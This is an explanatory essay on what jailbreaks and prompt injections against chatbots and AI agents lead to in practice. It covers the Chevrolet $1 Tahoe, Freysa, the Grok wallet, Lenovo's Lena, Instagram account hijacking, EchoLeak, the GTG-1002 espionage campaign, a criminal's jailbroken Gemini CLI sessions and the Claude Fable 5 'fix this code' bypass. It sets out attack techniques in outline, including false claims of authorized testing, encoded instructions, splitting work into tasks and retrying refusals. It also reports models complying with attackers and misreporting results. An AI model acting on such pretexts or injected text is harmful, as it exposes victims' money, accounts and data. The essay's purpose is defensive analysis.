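DPD's chatbot could insult the company, but it could not open a customer's account or pay anyone. If DPD had also let it issue refunds, the customer who got it to write a rude poem might have used the same trick, against the same safeguards, to get money. Business Standard reports Microsoft's view that the severity of a jailbreak depends on its consequences, such as unauthorized access, and not on the technique alone.

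A useful test is to ask what an attacker can get through the system that an ordinary user cannot. This is uplift again, measured against ordinary access. A reader who tricks the detective-novel bot into naming the murderer gains almost nothing, but one who uses the same trick to get a stranger's home address gains something no shop or library would provide.

The security firm Blue41 thinks companies are partly right not to care about jailbreaks yet, but expects the risk to grow as models take over payments and communication. Jailbreaks that expose private data already matter, because such data is valuable to a thief mainly when it isn't available elsewhere. According to the ICML workshop talk, the more pressing privacy concern is now that a model will pass on private data someone has given it to work with, rather than repeat its training data.

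### Promises

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, noticed that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT. Futurism reports that a programmer asked it for computer code and got some. His screenshots spread, others tried the bot too, and one user got it to accept $1 for a 2024 Tahoe, a large SUV. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, the user had manipulated the bot into agreeing with any statement. The bot called the sale "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies".

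The pranksters gained some attention and a little free use of ChatGPT, but nobody got a car for a dollar. Futurism reports that the offer did not stand. The Autopian could not confirm that the screenshots were authentic, because similar chatbots it tried about a day later refused questions unrelated to cars. That restriction probably prevented more embarrassing screenshots, but the dealer's money was safe because the bot could only write about a sale. It could not change a price, sign a contract or hand over the keys.

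Free use of a paid model is a real but small gain for an attacker. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* describes viral posts claiming that customer-service bots at the restaurant chains McDonald's and Chipotle would write code for anyone. Both claims appear to be fake, and Chipotle said its bot doesn't use generative AI. The article treats similar reports about Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, as genuine. An operator can limit this loss by capping each visitor's usage, even if it can't prevent every off-topic answer.

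One British shop owner came closer to losing money. He said that a customer spent an hour flattering the shop's chatbot about its arithmetic until it invented a code for an 80% discount. The Russian site Championat retells his account, which nobody seems to have verified. According to the owner, the customer then placed an £8,000 order, planning to pay a fifth of the price, and threatened to sue when he objected. He cancelled the order by hand. The code did not exist in the shop's system, so a checkout that accepted only valid codes would have stopped the customer.

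#### When the operator has to pay

A company may still have to honour what its chatbot says to an honest customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's web page on bereavement fares, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused the discount.

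In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

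In this case, the chatbot made an error without being attacked, and a customer believed it, so a defence against jailbreaks would not have helped. Having the chatbot display the airline's policy word for word, instead of writing its own version, probably would have helped.

The decision also suggests why the buyer of the $1 Tahoe would have had a much weaker claim. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Someone who has manipulated a chatbot into agreeing with everything can hardly claim to have reasonably relied on its agreement.

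The case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal scholars, calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem superficially. Air Canada also did not produce the contract terms it relied on, so the result doesn't show how an airline with a clear disclaimer would have fared. But commercial pressure seems to be moving in the same direction as the ruling. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses bear the cost when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

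### Money the model can send

Freysa, an AI agent in a public game in November 2024, controlled a fund of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to send the money to anyone. Players paid to try to talk it into releasing the money. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more, and 70% of the fees went into the fund. After 195 players had made 482 attempts, one got the agent to mistake a payout for an incoming donation and collected $47,316.

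The agent withstood 481 of the 482 attempts, or 99.8%. For a chatbot that only writes rude poems, this would be an excellent result, but here a single failure emptied the fund. If every attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.998^1,000 ≈ 86%

Charging for attempts helps less than it might seem, and most operators don't charge attackers at all. Willison reports in *0xfreysa/agent* that the price of a message had reached $444.36 by the end. The prize was $47,316, so a message at that price was worth sending for anyone who thought it had more than about a 0.94% chance of success.

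The players had agreed to the rules and knew what they might lose, so the contest did little harm. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, points out that anyone could inspect the agent's instructions and source code, which makes it a fairer test than one with a hidden prompt. The contest shows that a written instruction gives little protection when the model can still make the transfer. A real treasury could use safeguards that would have ended the game, such as not letting the agent make transfers or having a separate program hold every payment until a person approved it.

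In May 2026, an attacker stole about $150,000 in tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet created for Grok, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. Bankr, a service that carries out cryptocurrency transactions, had created the wallet automatically, as it does for any X account that interacts with it. Another report, listed in the AI Incident Database, puts the loss at $200,000. Bankr said it had recovered about 80% of the funds and that the rest was in dispute.

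According to CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker appears to have widened the wallet's transfer privileges before posting an encoded message on X. Grok's reply led Bankr's system to release the money. Anyone can ask Grok to decode a message, and normally the only result is text, but Bankr had connected Grok's replies to a wallet.

In *How Grok got prompt-injected*, Rivera Campos (2026) identifies two failures: the prompt injection itself, and a system that had more power to act than was safe. Training Grok to recognize coded instructions would help against similar messages, but attackers could look for another disguise. If Bankr never accepted a public post as permission to spend, these attacks would fail however the instructions were disguised.

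### Other people's accounts

In August 2025, Cybernews researchers reported that they could use Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot, to get into the accounts of the company's support staff. They got Lena to produce an answer containing web code, according to BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions*. When a browser displayed the answer, it ran the code and could send the attacker a session cookie, data that shows a website that someone has already logged in. If Lena passed the conversation to an employee, the attacker could get that employee's cookie too.

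An attacker could have used the sensitive information Lenovo's chatbot revealed to enter the support system without a password and see live chats, according to Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*. Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* (2025) adds that the researchers thought attackers might also have moved on to other parts of the company's network, though they don't report having done this themselves. The researchers told Lenovo, which took steps to protect its systems.

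Refusal training would be a poor defence here, because a chatbot has good reasons to write web code and the code does nothing until a browser runs it. OODA Loop's *Critical flaw plagues Lenovo AI chatbot* traces the problem to weak checks on the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Attacks of this kind have existed for decades, and websites' standard defence is to display text from strangers as plain text, so that the browser doesn't run any code in it. Lenovo needed to treat its chatbot's answers the same way, because a stranger could largely determine their content.

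#### The Instagram hijackings

The best-documented case of 2026 is the Instagram breach, because the platform's owner, Meta, had to report it to state officials. In March, Meta announced an AI support assistant. According to Gadget's *Meta launches AI support*, the assistant could take actions such as resetting passwords on Facebook, and Meta planned to extend these powers to Instagram. By the end of May, strangers were using an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts.

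Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video released by pro-Iran hackers in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password. Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. They also took short account names, which they claimed were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

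The filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected and dates the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. SecurityWeek explains that the number may be lower, because Meta could not exclude owners who had reset their own passwords. The intruders could have read private messages and seen contact details and dates of birth, though Meta said it did not know what they had accessed.

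In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says the AI tool worked as intended, but separate code failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account because of a bug. News reports mostly described hackers tricking the chatbot. If Meta is right, the attackers may not have needed to manipulate the model. They asked for a reset link and gave their own address, and the system sent the link.

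The explanation is convenient for Meta, since an ordinary bug sounds less alarming than a chatbot that gives away accounts. But it also means Meta let anyone who could chat with the tool request a password reset without a working check. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots, like human support staff, can be talked into granting access. A working email check would have stopped the attack however easy the chatbot was to persuade, because the reset link could have gone only to the owner's address.

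Two-step login would also have helped, since the hackers said their method failed on accounts that used it. Meta wrote that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and would repair the email check before bringing the tool back. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* says hijackings reportedly continued for a day after Meta announced a fix. Neither Meta's statement nor the article makes clear why.

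#### A company's good name

Sometimes an attacker wants to exploit people's trust in a chatbot's operator. *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties by testing customer-service chatbots. Some could email a customer a transcript of the chat. He found that he could use this feature to make a company send someone else a deceptive message from its own support address.

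The wording of such a message adds almost nothing to what fraudsters can do, since they can write their own. A genuine company address is much harder to get, and it makes the recipient more likely to trust the message. The operator could send transcripts only to an address the customer has already confirmed, and leave out any text that a stranger could use to write the email. Heaton recommends separately checking each action a chatbot can take, which makes sense because a bot that is safe for answering questions may not be safe for sending mail.

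### A whole company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, can read much of what an employee can. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents as material it can access. An employee who persuades Copilot to summarize their own inbox gains nothing improper, but an outsider who gets the same summary sees information they aren't authorized to read.

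Researchers at Aim Labs showed in 2025 that an outsider could get such data by sending one email. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe it as a prompt injection that needed no login to the company's systems and no click from the victim. The email got past both a safeguard that removed links and a Microsoft classifier designed to detect such attacks.

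The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that EchoLeak scored 9.3 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, that Microsoft had fixed it, and that there was no evidence of malicious use. EchoLeak therefore did less known damage than the Instagram breach, though the data it could expose was probably more valuable to a spy or a competitor.

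In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), Willison attributes such attacks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": the system has access to private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the theft. If Copilot can't read private files, there is nothing for the attacker to steal, and if it can't send anything out, the data stays inside the company.

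An email assistant has to read incoming mail to be much use, and most employees would get little from one that can't read private files. It is usually easiest to restrict how data can leave, for instance by preventing the assistant from contacting unfamiliar websites. The researchers who found EchoLeak argued for another restriction, that an outsider's email should not be able to interact with privileged data, particularly when a language model is interpreting the email.

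#### An agent with more access than its user

The danger can also come from inside a company. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede reports on a month of red-teaming two AI assistants that employees used through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The assistants acted with the broad permissions of their own service accounts instead of those of the person asking.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it has authority from one party and uses it on behalf of another. Suppose an assistant can open payroll files that a junior employee can't. If the employee asks it for a colleague's salary, only a refusal by the model keeps the salary private. If the assistant instead uses the permissions of whoever is asking, it can't open the files for the junior employee, so a jailbreak would gain them nothing. The payroll manager could still use the assistant normally.

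### Putting the limits outside the model

In many of these cases, the operator could have set a limit that no conversation could change. Security engineers hold that a program should have only the access it needs for its job, a rule they call least privilege. They also treat a model's output as untrusted, so other software checks it before acting on it, as it would check a stranger's input.

The bakery's chatbot can show how this works. Suppose the bakery now lets it handle refunds. A poor design gives the chatbot access to the bank account and tells it to refund only customers with a genuine complaint. In a better one, the chatbot can only fill in a form with an order number and an amount, and an ordinary program then makes four checks:

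1. The order belongs to the customer who is logged in.
2. The bakery has not already refunded it.
3. The amount is no more than the customer paid.
4. The money goes back to the card that paid for the order.

A customer who jailbreaks this chatbot can still get a refund for a good loaf. The bakery loses the money, but a customer could get the same refund by lying to a human assistant. The customer can't get another person's money or more than the price of the loaf, however persuasive the prompt. The bakery could also have staff approve any refund above £20.

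The damage from a given bypass rate depends on limits like these. If 1,000 people try to cheat the bakery and 2% succeed, a £5 limit keeps the loss to £100. If each success could take £10,000 from the bank account, the same bypass rate could cost up to £200,000, and the bakery would have to make bypasses 2,000 times rarer to bring the expected loss down to £100.

At the DEF CON security conference in 2025, a researcher named Sharbat demonstrated a customer-service agent that emailed him the contents of a customer database. According to SC Media, he explained that developers filter what goes into an agent and what comes out, but that "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools". CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the agent was a replica of one used by the consulting firm McKinsey and was connected to test data, so no real customers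 lost anything. The demonstration shows how such a design can fail, but not that McKinsey's own agent had the same weakness.

Business Standard reports similar advice from Microsoft. Companies should assume that someone may manipulate the model, and should restrict its access to sensitive data, monitor what it does and require human approval for sensitive tasks. But an assistant may save employees little time if they have to approve every email it sends, and they may start approving emails without reading them. An operator therefore has to decide which actions are rare and damaging enough to justify a delay. Changing the email address on an account is a good candidate, because most people seldom do it and a mistake can lose them the account.

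The operator also doesn't always control the permissions. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks have detected personal AI agents in their customers' accounts. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can generally do whatever the customer can, including things the customer never meant to allow. The bank could offer a separate login that lets an agent read a balance but not send money.

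### When the model is the judge

Limited permissions give less protection when the model's job is to make a decision. Companies use AI models to remove forbidden posts and screen for fraud, and some reviewers use them to assess research papers. A model in this role may have no access to private files or bank accounts, but its verdict is itself valuable, and it has to read material from people who want a favourable one.

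Those people have a lasting reason to cheat. A scammer whose posts keep disappearing loses income every day and will keep looking for wording that gets through, whereas the prankster at the Chevrolet dealer could lose interest after one screenshot. Meta said in the announcement covered by Gadget that its new enforcement systems had caught 5,000 scam attempts a day in early tests that no review team had found. If that figure is right, the benefit is substantial, but the figure comes from Meta's own tests, and scammers will adapt once the systems are in use.

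Prompt injection could influence peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that some authors had put instructions in their papers that human readers could not see, telling AI models to write positive reviews. A reviewer who pasted such a paper into a chatbot might have received an assessment that the author had arranged. Positive reviews make it easier to publish, which can help an author's career.

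One professor defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. The hidden text would have had no effect on a reviewer who read the paper. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits the author whenever a reviewer falls into the trap. Text that made the model insert a strange but harmless phrase would have exposed the reviewer without improving the verdict. The reports show that authors tried to influence reviews, but not how many reviews they changed.

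A journal could remove the hidden text by giving the model only what a human reader can see. But an author can also flatter or mislead the model with visible text, and can test different versions on the same commercial chatbot before submitting the paper. It is safer to limit what the model's verdict decides. The model might point out possible errors for a human reviewer to check, while a person who has read the paper decides whether to publish it. In fraud screening, there are too many payments for people to examine each one, but a bank can treat the model's approval as one signal among several and send a random sample of approved payments to human investigators. A fraudster who has learned to fool the model still risks being caught, which would also reveal the model's weakness to the bank.

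## Jailbroken models that act as well as write

The bakery can cap its losses because it decides what its chatbot can reach. When an attacker jailbreaks a model and connects it to their own tools, nobody sets such limits, so the model can run any program and contact any website that the attacker's computer can. The only remaining obstacles are the model provider's safeguards and the target's defences.

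A model with tools, or agent, picks a command, runs it, reads the result and picks the next one, until it finishes or gets stuck. A chatbot that only writes leaves most of this work to the user, who must know where to type the command and what an error message means. Many would-be attackers lack that knowledge, and others lack the time. An agent can make up for much of both, at least for crimes carried out on a computer. It still can't handle chemicals or grow a virus, so that work still requires the practical skill that beginners lacked in the laboratory trial.

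### Code is text too

A chatbot that can only write text is less safe than people often assume, because a user can copy a program it writes into another window and run it. If the program fails, the user can paste the error message into the chat and ask for a correction. Someone who does this repeatedly needs to understand the program only slightly better than someone using an agent does.

The main difference between a jailbroken chatbot and a jailbroken agent is speed. Suppose an intrusion takes 2,000 commands. If a user needs a minute to copy each command from the chatbot and paste back the result, the work takes about 33 hours. An agent that runs two commands a second finishes in about 17 minutes. A patient attacker might accept 33 hours for one target, but 30 targets would take about 1,000 hours by hand.

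A developer also can't keep a model text-only once it sells programmers access, because they can connect the model to whatever they like. So for computer crime, whether a jailbreak yields "only text" depends largely on what tools the attacker connects to the model.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected spies using Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run programs. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

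The attackers needed a jailbreak, though a simple one. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked like routine technical work. Real security testers make many of the same requests, and Claude had no way to check who was asking.

#### How much Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and gave approval before Claude exploited a weakness, used stolen passwords to move further into a network, or took data out. In one example, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

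Claude's share of the work does not measure uplift, because a state agency with enough trained staff could perhaps have carried out the same intrusions more slowly. In that case, Claude mainly saved labour. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, which is consistent with this possibility. Nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without Claude.

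Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic considers such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They are probably a smaller obstacle than errors in a weapon recipe, because a false password fails at the first login and the attacker can try something else.

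#### Doubts about the account

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The company didn't name the victims or set out its evidence that the Chinese state was involved. It also left out indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses, which would have let other defenders look for the same intruders. Outside security researchers criticized that omission and questioned whether Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic reported.

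Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90% is hard to check. It is based on the number of requests, their speed, which reached several operations per second, and patterns of activity. Nobody could have typed each request at that speed, but the attackers' own software also kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next. Some of the work that Claude seems to have done independently may therefore have been ordinary automation.

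Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches misuse. But it says it notified affected organizations and the authorities, who could contradict an invented story. Its central claim, that attackers used Claude to run parts of real intrusions, is credible. The exact split of work between Claude and the attackers is less certain, as is the attackers' identity.

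### The Russian-speaking criminal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's statement that "Russian cybercriminals" have used jailbreaks probably goes back to one man, who calls himself "bandcampro". *Six Minutes to Compromise*, by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, analyses more than 200 of his sessions with Gemini CLI, Google's agent for running commands on a computer. The logs run from 19 March to 21 April 2026. TrendAI describes him only as Russian-speaking. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) calls him Russian in its headline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay, written in August, seems to refer to him in the plural.

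The man told Gemini that he was an authorized security tester, and the tool carried that claim over into later sessions. He then used Gemini to control eight hijacked computers at a dental clinic. By TrendAI's count, Gemini produced 89% of the text in the logs, and he produced the rest. TrendAI also credits Gemini with all the coding, 80% of the design and 90% of the troubleshooting.

The six minutes in the title are how long Gemini took to set up a new server when he moved his operation. He gave the instruction at 12:42, and the server was running by 12:48. But when he came back from a break at 14:20, none of the clinic's computers had connected. They were all back under his control at 15:22, two hours and 40 minutes after he began, which is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging.

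#### What he gained

*One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona*, TrendAI's earlier report on the same man, calls him low-skilled and lists more crimes. He cracked the passwords of 29 website administrators, got into at least one company and emptied at least one victim's cryptocurrency wallet. Posing as an American patriot, he also ran a channel with about 17,000 subscribers and promoted a cryptocurrency that never earned him much. TrendAI concludes that AI increased the scale of his operation but did not guarantee large-scale success.

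According to TrendAI, an experienced developer could have written the code for controlling the clinic's computers within a day. The model would therefore have saved a skilled criminal about a day's work, but this man may not have been able to run the operation without it.

#### Whether he needed the jailbreak

He probably needed the jailbreak for some of the work. Gemini sets up servers and fixes connection errors for any web developer, but it should have refused a request that openly described searching a doctor's files without permission.

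The jailbreak also didn't work every time. The session logs in TrendAI's second report contain refusals, although its first report describes Gemini's safeguards as "completely off". Gemini refused his request for a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible, even though he had presented the target as a test system. When he couldn't get around a refusal, he moved on to something else. At other times, Gemini declined to do a step but suggested how he could do it by hand, which did little to protect the victims.

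### Other attackers in 2026

Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied logs that AI tools had left on attackers' machines. It found no sophisticated jailbreaks. The attacker usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. After a refusal, one attacker switched to a model without safeguards. Anyone can do the same with open-weight models.

Another attacker, who knew little about programming, asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test his own network. The model began to object when his questions suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people, but it had already built the basic tool. After that, he had to argue with the model whenever he wanted it to fix the tool.

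A third attacker was building a system to send bulk email to millions of old addresses. The model warned him that his message was close to phishing, but withdrew the objection after he claimed, without evidence, that the recipients had once used his website. Most of the programming needed no jailbreak, because lawful businesses also send bulk email.

Talos's evidence is biased towards careless attackers, since careful ones leave fewer logs, so it may exaggerate how often a crude pretext is enough. But even a careful attacker has no reason to try anything more elaborate when a plain lie works.

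#### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists five of the report's hacking cases.

| Anthropic's label | Who the attackers were | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies | Targeted more than 20 organizations; stole over 300,000 identity records from one government body |
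| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organizations; found unknown flaws in a major security product |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminal | Took 26 gigabytes from one victim; attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
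| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

Anthropic doesn't say whether these attackers needed a jailbreak. Some of the work, such as looking for flaws in a copy of a security product, resembles what legitimate researchers do, so Claude might have helped without a jailbreak. Extracting strangers' personal records is much harder to pass off as research. Outsiders can't see the conversations, so they can't tell how often Claude refused or what changed its response.

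For a month, the French-speaking activist worked only with access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. His requests appeared to come from those customers, so banning his own account would not have stopped him.

None of the five operations used Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. That fits the company's claim that its stronger safeguards on those models work, but it could also mean that older models were good enough for these crimes, or that Anthropic missed some misuse.

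#### How much skill still matters

Anthropic concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Talos reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that an attacker's skill largely determines what AI can do for them. In its logs, beginners built poor tools that they couldn't improve, while experts built highly effective ones. Check Point Research, at another security company, also found that a good method for using AI, combined with expertise in the field, set attackers apart in early 2026.

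Selection explains part of the difference, since Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, not typical ones. The activist's case shows that one person with an agent can now do work that once took a team, but most people with an agent probably get results closer to what the man with the televisions got. If so, agents have lowered the skill needed for a crude attack more than the skill needed for a good one.

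More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more damage. Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. An agent lets an attacker hit more targets at lower cost, but the damage at each target depends on what the attacker finds there.

### What an agent can do alone

AISI has measured how far a model can get in a cyberattack without human help. Its test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

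In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished one simulated attack in six of ten attempts, and that GPT-5.5 had finished it in three. The newer version's improvement on the older one's three could be luck, since a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack three times, which no model had done before, so a real improvement is likely. Epoch AI likewise describes the April version that Anthropic gave to selected partners as much stronger than an earlier one, whose hacking skills were close to GPT-5.5's.

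AISI told the models to attack, so these tests measured the models' ability rather than their safeguards. The results show what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak that removed every refusal. The target was also easier than most real ones because the models started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but does not conclude that it could beat good defences.

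### Why a jailbreak has to last

A jailbreak only has to work once to get the answer to a question about a single fact. A network attack takes many steps in order, and the jailbreak has to work at each step that the safeguards might block. A jailbreak with a 95% chance of working on each request is excellent for one question, but the chance of getting through 32 independent requests without a refusal is about 19% (0.95^32).

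However, a refusal stops the attack only if the attacker can't try again. If the attacker can retry each refused request once, with the same 95% chance that the model complies, the chance of getting through all 32 steps rises to about 92%. AISI got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's occasional refusals in its hacking tests by repeating the task a few times. A developer that suspends the account or has someone review it after the first serious refusal therefore gets much more protection from the same refusal rate.

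This calculation treats all requests alike, but real requests differ. Gemini repeatedly helped run the hijacked computers but refused to build the self-spreading program. A model may help an attacker with dozens of harmless-looking steps but refuse the most important one, leaving the attacker to fail or do that step by hand.

Long tasks also require the model to stay competent. *The Last Ones* has 32 steps. If they were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish three times in ten, and 98.4% to finish six times in ten. A jailbreak tax of only two percentage points per step, which could be negligible for a single answer, would therefore halve the better model's chance of finishing.

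Agents also lose track of what they are doing. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how they assume that an earlier step worked or that they are still in the right folder, and how these small errors accumulate. Gemini, working for the Russian-speaking criminal, had used a victim's stolen passwords to find a way towards a company's internal systems, but it lost track of the task when the session grew too long. The safeguards had not stopped him, so a better model might have completed the attack.

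A jailbreak that works on an agent can also be harder to find. CNAS writes that AISI needed hours to jailbreak Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges but days to extend the jailbreak to long agentic tasks. But AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked in both settings.

Developers also have more time to notice an attack by an agent, which may keep sending requests for hours or days, than a single dangerous answer, which reaches the user as soon as the model writes it. Anthropic says GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but the group had already broken into several organizations by the time Anthropic banned its accounts. An attacker can make each request look innocent by splitting the work among many sessions, as GTG-1002 did, but then needs software or people to coordinate them.

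## How jailbreak severity is rated, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer usually has to decide how urgent it is before any criminal has used it. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the model was offline for almost three weeks. They had no agreed scale that could have settled the dispute, but three proposals for such a scale appeared between late June and November.

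### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch. Anthropic said that red-teamers inside and outside the company had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, CyberScoop reports.

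Within days, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had got past the safeguards. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the problem with the White House by phone. It is unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5 or when it first contacted Anthropic.

On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models. US law treats giving a controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even if that person lives in the United States, so the order also covered some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. that day. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict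 an AI model, and that it did so after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

### What the jailbreak produced

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who read a report on the jailbreak at Anthropic's request. In her description, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

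A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker can use a list of its repairs to find flaws to exploit against anyone still running the old code. Similarly, the bakery's chatbot might refuse to reveal the sourdough recipe but give most of it away to a customer who pasted in a bad guess and asked it to correct the mistakes.

Anthropic adds that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, while Moussouris describes scripts for testing repairs. Both may be describing the same thing, because a script that tests a repair often has to attempt the attack the repair should stop.

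#### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos.

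The company had a strong interest in this result because its newest product was offline. But a false claim would have been risky, since the other models were publicly available and anyone with Amazon's code samples could repeat the comparison.

The choice of flaws is a bigger reason for caution. Some were already public, and the researchers had planted others. If the flaws were easy to find, strong and weak models would all find them, and the comparison wouldn't reveal any difference in ability. Anthropic showed that Fable 5's answers in Amazon's tests added little or nothing to what other models could provide, but not what the same request would have produced on code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find.

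#### Moussouris's reading

Moussouris has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity and used to work at Microsoft. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison reproduces, that Anthropic was not paying her and that Fable 5's response was "the model working as intended" for defence. She argued that defenders need to be able to ask for a repair, an explanation of why it matters and a test that it works. She thought Amazon's technique could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to block it would only weaken the model for defenders.

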